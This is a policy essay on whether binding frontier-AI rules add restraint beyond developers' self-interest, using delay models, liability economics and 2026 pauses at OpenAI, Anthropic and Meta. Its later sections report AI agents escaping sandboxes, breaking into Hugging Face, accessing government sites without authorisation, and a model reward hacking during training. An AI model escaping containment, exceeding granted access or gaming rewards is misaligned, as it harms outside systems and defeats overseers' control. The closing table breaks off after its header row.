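# When binding rules on frontier AI add restraint beyond developers' own self-interest

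## What does it mean for a rule to add restraint?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the best-known American ones. These companies sometimes postpone a training run, withhold a model from the public or pay for extra safeguards when no law requires it, and in 2026 several of them did so openly. Governments have begun to require such caution by law. It is hard to establish whether such a law makes a developer more careful than it would have been anyway, because a developer can comply fully without changing anything it does.

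*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can serve many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition includes "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities, so much of the precaution has to come before anyone knows whether it was necessary.

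### Where developers can hold back

Developers first train a frontier model by using many computer chips to adjust its internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Further training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks over many steps. Restraint at this stage means postponing a training run, making it smaller or stopping it partway. Anderljung and colleagues suggested assessing risks before training starts and avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the same year, proposed that all frontier developers pause certain research and development if tests find dangerous capabilities.

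Between training and release, only the developer's own staff use a model. They test it, write software with it and, increasingly, use it to help build its successor. Restraint at this stage means limiting who may use the model, cutting its access to outside systems or keeping it away from certain kinds of work. Outsiders see little of this stage, and a rule can easily fail to cover it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would cover only systems that an operator offers to others. But the bill responds to an incident in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out, that incident began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

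A developer can choose how widely to release a model. It can publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) so that anyone can run it, offer it through a chat service with filters, open it to a few selected customers, or withhold it. It can also keep monitoring the model after release and tighten the safeguards when users discover new abilities.

A developer shows restraint when it gives something up by delaying, limiting or forgoing a training run, internal use or release, or by paying for safeguards. Under this definition, a company that postpones a model because its chips arrived late, or because the model is not yet good enough to sell, shows no restraint, though the delay may look the same from outside.

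### Laws, promises and self-interest

A binding rule is a legal or treaty obligation that a party cannot drop at will and whose breach has consequences. For example, the Lieu bill, which was still in committee in late November 2026, would impose fines of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Some states have already enacted binding rules. According to *United States*, a survey of the field by the lawyer Tam, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and notify the state of critical incidents, New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

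A voluntary commitment is a published promise that the developer may revise or withdraw without legal penalty. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made one at the White House, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the companies may legally withdraw from it.

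Comparing AI with finance makes the difference between binding rules and voluntary standards easier to see. American brokers belong to FINRA, an industry body that writes binding rules subject to government approval and modification. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compared FINRA with the Frontier Model Forum, through which most major AI developers coordinate their risk management. The Forum has no statutory authority or government oversight, and membership is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its standards can ignore them or leave.

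The distinction between binding rules and voluntary standards is not absolute. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable to do and may use such standards to decide that. This force is indirect, since a negligence suit ordinarily follows an injury, and a developer cannot know beforehand which standard a court will adopt.

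Self-interested restraint serves the developer's own profit, reputation, security or survival and would occur without a legal duty to hold back. But one reason developers give for being careful on their own account is fear of lawsuits, which exist because of law. The restraint a new rule adds is therefore whatever goes beyond what developers would show with the same courts, contracts and liability but without that rule.

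### Two rival claims

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that further rules are redundant. He wrote in September 2026 that every developer has the "responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safe training allows, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his reasons. Users will not want an agent that departs from their instructions, so trustworthiness sells, and a company whose system does harm faces liability. As an example, he said Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to do the same. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar argument about market pressure. If they are right, a law that requires caution mostly requires what sensible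 companies already do.

Their opponents accept that these motives exist but doubt that they survive pressure. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Anthropic voluntarily committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to its systems and staff, and he called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. A Lawfare article on the limits of self-regulation argues that one company's lax practices weaken the incentives of others to take care. Another Lawfare article attributes the problem to liability itself. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so it has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount, which the victims bear. On this account, private caution works tolerably for modest harms and worst for the largest, which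 frontier regulation exists to prevent. Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough.

Developers disagree about how they should be regulated. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five of them. Anthropic favours a new agency that could block a release posing a significant risk of catastrophe. In 2023, Microsoft proposed licences for deployment. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI would strengthen the existing federal testing centre but does not address whether it should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects the premise of review before release. These positions are not evidence of how much restraint a rule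 would add, because a company may ask for a rule it already follows so that its competitors bear the same expense.

Zuckerberg also makes an argument that fits poorly with his first. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quoted him as saying that any policy that slows American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. But a policy that slows releases by a month is not redundant. Both arguments can hold only if the extra month goes beyond what safety requires. In that case, he and Amodei agree that a rule could add restraint but disagree about whether the added restraint is worthwhile.

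### The difference a rule makes

Added restraint is the restraint developers show under a rule minus the restraint they would have shown without it. The second quantity is hard to determine because it is counterfactual. Scholars of international agreements use a related term, depth, for how far an agreement moves its parties from what they would otherwise have done.

Suppose a law requires one month of safety testing before release. One developer would have waited two months in any case. It still waits two months, and the law adds nothing. Its competitor would have released its model at once. The competitor now waits a month, and the law adds a month. More generally, let *m* be the period that the law requires and *w* the period that a developer would have waited without it:

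added restraint = *m* − *w* if *w* is less than *m*, and 0 otherwise.

So a developer that would have waited two weeks waits about two weeks longer because of the law. The formula holds only if the developer's own testing counts towards the legal month and the cautious developer does not come to regard one month as enough. If it did, the law would have shortened its wait by a month.

The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that was before Congress in late 2026, comes close to this example. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that an executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The bill would require developers to submit such models to the National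 Security Agency for a 30-day review before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The basic review period would add no time for a developer that already planned to give the government 30 days and wait for the answer, but the requirement could add a month or two for one that planned to give none. The bill could also add restraint other than delay, because deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. That could bind even a developer that had planned a longer wait, if the agency asked for a safeguard the developer did not intend to build.

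Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whether or not the rule caused it. In the one-month example both developers comply fully, though the law changed the conduct of only one. Compliance would also be full if every developer in the industry would have waited two months without the law. Full compliance therefore doesn't show that a rule had any effect. A breach doesn't prove that a rule failed, either. A developer that would have released at once, but waits three weeks because of the law, has broken the law and still held back three weeks longer than it otherwise would have.

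The same reasoning applies to promises. Sanger (2026) noted that many of the executives who signed the White House commitment were already taking the steps it sets out. One of those steps was to embed outside experts in the development process, which Anthropic had announced earlier that month. If Anthropic follows through on that step, we can't infer that the commitment made it do so.

A rule can add restraint in at least five ways:

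- It can raise the minimum for a willing developer, one that would have taken some precautions but fewer than the rule requires.
- It can cover unwilling developers, whom a voluntary pledge leaves out, as the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026 left out Google and Meta, which, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported, had not signed.
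- It can give assurance, meaning grounds for believing that rivals are holding back too, to a developer that would wait if the others did.
- It can make a promise hard to withdraw, so that a developer which meant to be careful stays careful after its circumstances change.
- It can reveal information, through duties to test and report, that leads the developer, its customers or a regulator to act on a danger they would have missed.

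The first two follow directly from the formula. Assurance requires more care with *w*, which stands for what a developer would have done, not what it would have preferred to do. Two companies may each prefer to wait two months but release at once for fear that the other will release first. In that case *w* is zero for both, and a one-month law adds a month to each. The fourth way depends on time. A developer with a comfortable lead might wait two months this year but not at all next year, when a competitor is close behind. The same law would add nothing in the first year and a month in the second, so an assessment based only on the first year would understate its effect.

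### The shadow of regulation

Companies see laws coming, and an expected law or investigation can affect their behaviour before any duty applies. This effect is called the shadow of regulation. The example so far has left it out by supposing that a developer's behaviour without the law is fixed and, in principle, knowable.

Companies that expect a rule may restrain themselves before it passes, which reduces the restraint the rule itself adds. They had reason to do so at the end of 2026. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies, although *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what shape the effort would take. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) observed that members of both parties support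 mandatory risk frameworks for frontier developers, but that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any statute uncertain. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicted closer questioning about how companies test their models before release, and suggested steps to take now. Tam recommended stronger internal testing and a way to suspend autonomous functions where necessary. These recommendations do not establish how many companies followed them.

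If a developer does act on such advice, comparing its conduct before and after a law takes force gives the wrong measure of the law's effect. Suppose a developer would have released its models immediately if it expected no law. Because it expects a rule requiring one month of testing, it starts testing for three weeks, then extends this to a full month when the rule takes force. The comparison shows a gain of about one week, although the law and the expectation of it have together added a month. The comparison can also overstate the law's effect if a developer rushes out a model before the deadline, making its earlier conduct more reckless than it would have been with no law in prospect.

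The prospect of a law also makes it difficult to classify restraint that no law required. In September 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed Muse because it was right for people and for the company. Members of Congress had already introduced bills with mandatory rules for frontier developers. Those bills may or may not have influenced the delay. The absence of a legal duty does not settle the matter, because a company that hopes to persuade legislators that it needs no supervision has a reason to be careful while they are deciding. Such restraint would look voluntary but might fade if legislation became less likely.

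Better evidence would come from dated internal records. A release schedule that a developer drew up before anyone proposed a law gives a fairer estimate of *w* than one from the month before the law took effect. Without such records, an observer can compare developers covered by a rule with similar developers that are not, or look at a stage of the work that the rule does not cover, such as internal use under a law that applies only to release. Both comparisons are imperfect because a developer outside a rule may still expect to come under it.

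## Why would a developer hold back without being required to?

A developer that rushes out a dangerous model can hurt itself, and the more it stands to lose, the longer it will wait, even if no law requires it to. One accident can cause several kinds of loss, so a company that could easily bear one of them may still fear the others. Zuckerberg's claim that further rules are redundant is most persuasive when one counts all of these losses.

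### What a careless developer stands to lose

A developer's staff usually work with a model before any customer does, so an agent that deletes data or leaks the weights may well harm the developer first. This gives the developer a reason to protect its servers even if no law requires it.

A second reason is to attract and keep customers, who, as Zuckerberg argued, are more likely to buy from a company they trust. This pressure works best for faults that hurt the customer. A customer has much less reason to leave a developer whose model serves them well but also helps a stranger build a weapon. The stranger's victims can't take their business elsewhere if they aren't customers, but they can sue, and even a failed suit costs the company money and brings bad publicity.

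People who can build frontier models are scarce, and some hold strong views about safety, so a developer with a reputation for recklessness may also have to pay them more or lose them to a rival. Employees of AI companies have signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development, to which Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted about it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, dates the arrival of safety concerns in the mainstream to that resignation and post.

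Insurers and investors have money at stake as well. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can charge a careless client more or refuse to cover it. According to a 2013 article published by the Cato Institute, private insurers already replace or add to government safety standards and monitoring, while government agencies often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate and companies often outpace them. Investors lose their stake if a disaster ruins the company, but they also lose when a product comes late, so they may push for either caution or speed. As Alberto noted, some readers took Amodei's call for a slower pace as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. If they were right, that would partly support the redundancy claim, since companies would have a reason to be cautious without a law, but a company can market itself as cautious without being so.

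Finally, an accident could bring a harsher law than the one a developer hopes to avoid. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reported that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Fist and colleagues feared that a political backlash would produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. The threat is limited for now. Wiblin thought an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that at today's level of concern it would be hard to get the 67 Senate and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. A serious accident could quickly raise that concern. But a ban would affect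 the whole industry, so the developer that caused it would bear only part of the harm.

Together, these reasons make a serious case. They apply before any legislature has acted, and they get stronger as the danger grows, because a company that finds a worse fault has more to lose by releasing the model. A fixed waiting period in a statute, by contrast, is the same length for harmless and dangerous models.

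### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claiming that one careful company can make its competitors more careful. He called this the "Race to the Top" and stressed that it does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When a company becomes known for a responsible practice, some recruits choose it for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down. After a few do, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He compared the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to direct it. If he is right, caution helps a company hire and sell, and a careful leader increases how long its rivals would choose to wait without a law.

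The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own experience of recruiting, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but doubted that what candidates say reliably shows what they care about. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture and may mention a safety practice for that reason, so rival employers could misjudge how much the practice matters to recruits. He also considers Anthropic's own standard, the "top" of the race, badly inadequate. A company also has more influence on others when it is ahead, and staying ahead means developing powerful models quickly. Amodei acknowledged this tension but said the method still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

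He also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He offered this as proof of good faith, but it counts against the idea that caution pays for itself. If the market had fully rewarded Anthropic's restraint, the company would have made no lasting sacrifice. Amodei also doesn't think that market pressure makes law unnecessary. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported in June 2025 that he argued companies' incentives to disclose their safety work might change as models became more powerful, and that legislation could become necessary to keep them disclosing it.

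### How long would a developer wait?

A developer can have its own reasons to hold back and still hold back too little, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each month of delay costs a developer $1 billion. If it releases its model immediately, there is a 10% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and each month of further safety work halves that chance. Let *d* be the number of months it waits and *a* the share of the damage it would bear itself, through ruined systems, lost customers or court judgments.

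With no delay, the expected damage is 10% of $100 billion, or $10 billion. After *d* months it is $10 billion × 2^(−*d*), of which the developer bears the share *a*. A developer that cares only about its own losses therefore chooses *d* to minimise, in billions of dollars,

*d* + 10*a* × 2^(−*d*)

The first term is the cost of waiting and the second is the developer's expected loss from an accident. Waiting longer pays as long as the second term falls faster than the first rises. The two rates are equal when 10*a* × ln 2 × 2^(−*d*) = 1. Since 10 × ln 2 is about 6.93, the best delay for the developer is

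*d* = log₂(6.93*a*) months, or zero if that is negative.

A close rival raises the cost of delay because customers who do not want to wait can switch to it. If the cost doubles to $2 billion a month, the 6.93 in the formula becomes 3.47. This leaves out how the rival would respond.

| Developer's position | Delay it chooses | Remaining chance of an accident | Extra delay from a one-month rule | Extra delay from a 2.8-month rule |
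|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm (*a* = 1) | 2.8 months | 1.4% | none | none |
| Bears 30% (*a* = 0.3) | 1.1 months | 4.8% | none | 1.7 months |
| Bears 30% and has a close rival | under two days | 9.6% | almost a month | 2.7 months |
| Bears 10% (*a* = 0.1) | none | 10% | one month | 2.8 months |

A developer that bears all the harm from an accident would wait 2.8 months on its own, so a required wait of up to that length adds nothing. This is the situation Zuckerberg describes. A developer that bears 30% of the harm would already wait at least a month, but a two-month rule would make it wait about four weeks longer. A developer that bears less than about 14% would not wait at all by choice, so any required wait adds its full length. Faced with a close rival, the developer that bears 30% would also choose almost no wait, although it would lose just as much in an accident as before.

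When a developer loses profit to a rival, the rival's owners gain it and customers still get a model, so the profit isn't lost to society. If the original $1 billion a month is a true cost to society, the best delay for society is still 2.8 months, while the developer's choice has shrunk to less than two days. The $1 billion could be too high, because part of it may be profit that moves to someone else, in which case society should wait longer. It could also be too low, because users lose the benefits of the model while they wait and the developer doesn't count all of that loss. Society also gains less from one developer's delay if the rival's model is just as dangerous.

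A rule can also require too long a delay. Six months of delay would cost society $6 billion and leave about $0.2 billion of expected damage, for a total of about $6.2 billion. Without a rule, the developer that bears 30% of the harm and has no close rival would impose a total cost of about $5.9 billion. A six-month rule would therefore add nearly five months of restraint and leave society slightly worse off. Zuckerberg's complaint that regulation would slow American releases is consistent in this form. The result depends heavily on how quickly safety work reduces the danger. If the chance of an accident halved only every two months, society's best delay would rise to 3.6 months, but the developer bearing 30% would wait about three days.

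### Harm that falls on other people

The result of the calculation depends on *a*, which is below 1 whenever some of the damage falls on people who had no say in the release. Economists call such harm an externality. For example, a factory that dumps waste in a river saves money while the people downstream suffer the damage. Anderljung and colleagues gave excessive externalities as a reason for putting guardrails on AI. The classic remedy is liability. If courts make the developer pay for all the harm it causes, *a* rises to 1 and the developer's interest matches society's.

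This remedy fails when the developer cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Shavell (1986) modelled the behaviour of such parties, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so he treats the accident as he would one that caused $30,000 of damage. In the terms used above, his *a* is 0.3. Shavell concluded that judgment-proof parties take too little care and too often engage in activities they ought to avoid altogether. His example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

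Frontier AI could produce harm on that scale. Amodei warned in September 2026 that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Some developers could pay far more of that than others. A developer inside a large, profitable company such as Google has more to lose than one that depends on investors' money, so the risk of the same accident gives it a stronger incentive to hold back.

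Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, whether through lawsuits, departing customers or the destruction of the company's own systems. More financial reasons for caution therefore cannot raise *a* above the company's value divided by the harm. Only non-financial motives are exempt from this limit. An executive who believes that a model could kill millions of people, perhaps including his own family, may hold it back whatever the company is worth. But that protection depends on who runs the company and what he believes.

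The problem is milder if courts apply a negligence rule, under which a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was. Shavell showed that negligence gives a stronger incentive, because reasonable care removes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. In the example above, suppose the developer's whole share of the harm consists of court damages and courts regard waiting 2.8 months as reasonable care. A developer that can pay 40% of the harm would wait 1.5 months under strict liability but the full 2.8 months under negligence. One that can pay only 30% would still release early under negligence and risk the lawsuit. The negligence rule therefore helps when the harm is somewhat larger than a developer can pay for, but not when it is many times larger.

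Shavell found that judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy insurance, which the Cato article relied on as a way round the limit. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 judgment, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. For this reason *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concluded that insurance would have to be compulsory to correct the problem. The paper cited strong empirical evidence that environmental polluters behave as Shavell predicted, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) drew a similar lesson from nuclear power. It proposed that frontier developers be strictly liable for the gravest accidents up to a cap, with a duty to insure. Developers' solvency already limits what they pay, so a cap well above that level, backed by insurance,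 would increase what they pay.

Compulsory insurance might still make developers less careful. If an insurer cannot observe how well a client trains its staff or tests its models, it cannot charge less for care, and the client has less reason to be careful because the insurer bears its losses. Insurers know how to inspect a sprinkler system, but they have little experience judging whether a model will misbehave and few large accidents from which to calculate a price. At the largest scale, supervision by insurers therefore cannot replace a binding rule, because it would take a binding rule to get developers insured in the first place.

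### What existing tort law already does

Shavell had earlier asked when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should regulate safety directly. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the parties could pay for the harm
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
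- what each system costs to run

The first factor favours liability for frontier AI, since developers know far more about their models than any agency does. The cost of running the system probably also favours liability, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm. The risks that a developer will be insolvent or escape suit favour regulation, and both grow with the size and spread of the damage. Shavell concluded that liability should mainly govern the ordinary risks that lead to lawsuits, while the law should directly constrain significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper of the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither method is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators can set the wrong standard because they lack perfect information, and a regulator in the example above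 would not know that the right delay was 2.8 months.

Some people think liability is enough for now. Dean Ball, a former government official, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that the common law (law that judges develop case by case) already applies to AI. A statute shields internet platforms from many claims over what their users post, but in his view AI developers have not had the same protection. He saw no need for new laws on accountability, at least for the next few years, but he did propose requiring frontier developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks.

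American tort law, the law of civil claims for injury, gives his argument some support. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that it imposes a general duty of reasonable care towards everyone whom an activity foreseeably endangers. The duty does not depend on a contract, so it protects strangers as well as customers. If a user tells an agent to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, the developer may be liable for failing to guard against that behaviour. The developer may also be liable if it releases a model without reasonable safeguards and a criminal uses it to build a destructive computer worm. Courts can adapt to new technology without waiting for a statute, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Courts can also demand more than regulators do, because complying with regulations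 does not usually excuse a company from taking further reasonable care.

The same article gave several reasons why this incentive is weaker than it looks. A victim has to prove what caused her loss, and someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Courts may decline to hold a developer responsible for a criminal's actions, as some have declined to hold gun manufacturers responsible. Claims can take years or decades to reach judgment, and most viable claims settle without creating precedent. If a developer could pay 30% of the harm but would escape liability in two accidents out of three, its average share would fall to 10%, and by the calculation above it would not wait at all.

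Liability also leaves each developer to judge how dangerous its own model is, so the company most confident in its model will tend to release first, whether or not that confidence is justified. In the calculation, a developer that put the chance of an accident at 1% instead of 10% would not delay for a day, even if it bore all the harm. A rule requiring every developer to take certain precautions doesn't depend on that estimate. Negligence law can even discourage a company from finding out how dangerous its model is, because a record of known risks may help a plaintiff in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues concluded that tort law should complement regulation and cannot replace it. That is persuasive for the largest harms, but Ball's case is stronger for moderate and traceable ones, where a new rule may add little.

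Legislators may also weaken the incentive tort law provides. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed exempting certified developers from tort claims over misuse by their users, but not from claims over their own use of their models. Certification standards would then have to restrain developers where fear of lawsuits did before. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that such conditional exemptions reduce the incentive to do more than the standards require.

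### Training and internal use

Most of these private reasons are strongest when a model reaches the public. Customers can compare released models and leave a developer whose product misbehaves, but they cannot see how carefully it supervised a training run or what access it gave an unreleased model inside the company. The race to the top has the same weakness, since recruits and journalists can reward a practice only if they know about it. Outsiders know from Amodei's announcement that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

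Some incentives remain. The developer's own systems are most exposed at this stage, and tort law applies to harm that escapes from a laboratory. Van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm as a test. If the worm escapes and damages machines around the world, the company may be liable even though it released nothing. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that internal tests can hurt outsiders. But customers and courts respond to accidents that happen, so a developer that takes a large internal risk and avoids an accident may face no penalty.

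Suppose a developer bears 30% of the harm from a released model, and two-thirds of that share comes from customers who would leave. If customers would not learn of an accident during internal use, the developer bears only 10% of the harm from such an accident. In the calculation, it would delay release by about a month and would not delay internal use at all. Delaying internal use may also set the developer back more than delaying release, because a developer that cannot use its best model loses help in building the next one. Using AI to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, is one of the developments that led Amodei to call for a slower pace.

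Developers have less reason to hold back when they can train models in secret. Anthropic said in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Quartz reported, and that a company that carried on while others paused could take the lead. Amodei's proposals for legislation, as Common Dreams described them, include duties that apply before release, such as mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The market rarely punishes decisions made before release, so these duties are likely to add more restraint than similar duties at release, provided that someone can check compliance.

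A developer's staff are the main exception to this lack of scrutiny, because they can see what happens inside. They can object or resign, but the public may never hear why. Wiblin saw signs that large majorities in Congress might support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and requiring incidents to be reported to Congress. Both measures could expose internal lapses to the customers, investors and courts that can make carelessness expensive, though neither would itself order a developer to wait.

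## How much have developers held back on their own?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed important work several times in 2026, and Meta delayed a model. Except in one case in June, when the US government intervened, the developers did not cite any law requiring them to do so. Most of the delays lasted a few weeks, and the most drastic came after the developers' own agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them.

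### The breach of Hugging Face and OpenAI's response

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later recounted that by 4 July the agents had already caused an outage in one of its internal systems. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume, and the break-in followed. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

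After the break-in, OpenAI went much further. It immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

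OpenAI had another reason besides the breach. Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in it, looked as if it might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classes this ability as "Critical" and requires stronger safeguards for it. On 7 August the company announced that it would slow Astra's development until those safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did prove to be Critical, and that the large run restarted on 28 August while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI released Astra in early September, but limited its most advanced cyber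 functions to a small group of testers.

On 20 September OpenAI paused again, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, instead linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Both may have contributed. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as saying that weaknesses had let them "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". After repairs, training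 resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could think that training was still paused.

While training was stopped, OpenAI confirmed that it was also holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reported that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already described this problem in a July post about a model for long tasks, whose internal use it had paused. That model often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

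### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, because someone had misconfigured a test environment at an outside company and left it open to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident from its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model trains on, for several weeks. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* called the evaluation pause relatively minor. It described the training pause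 as plausibly much more expensive, though apparently smaller than OpenAI's.

Anthropic had held back earlier in the year too. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the assigned task). In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than its reviewers could vet them. During the freeze, it found problems in over 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. That spring it let only a handful of organisations use Mythos Preview because it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. A public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic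 releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is different because, by his account, no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees off teams that advance frontier capabilities, partly to work on alignment. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company may delay pretraining further if it isn't satisfied in January.

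### The June order

In June the US government, rather than the developer, decided to restrict two models. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the order partly to a disagreement over a suspected way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Because sorting users by nationality was difficult, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the order in under three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

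This is the only episode of the year in which we can say with some confidence what the developer would have done otherwise. Anthropic had just put Fable 5 on sale and would presumably have kept selling it, so the order added restraint for as long as it lasted. The gain in safety is harder to judge. Anthropic maintained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the reported technique had produced only routine defensive work, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

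In the table, "none cited" means that the developer named no legal duty. It may still have had one.

| Episode in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped or waited | Length | How it ended | Legal duty |
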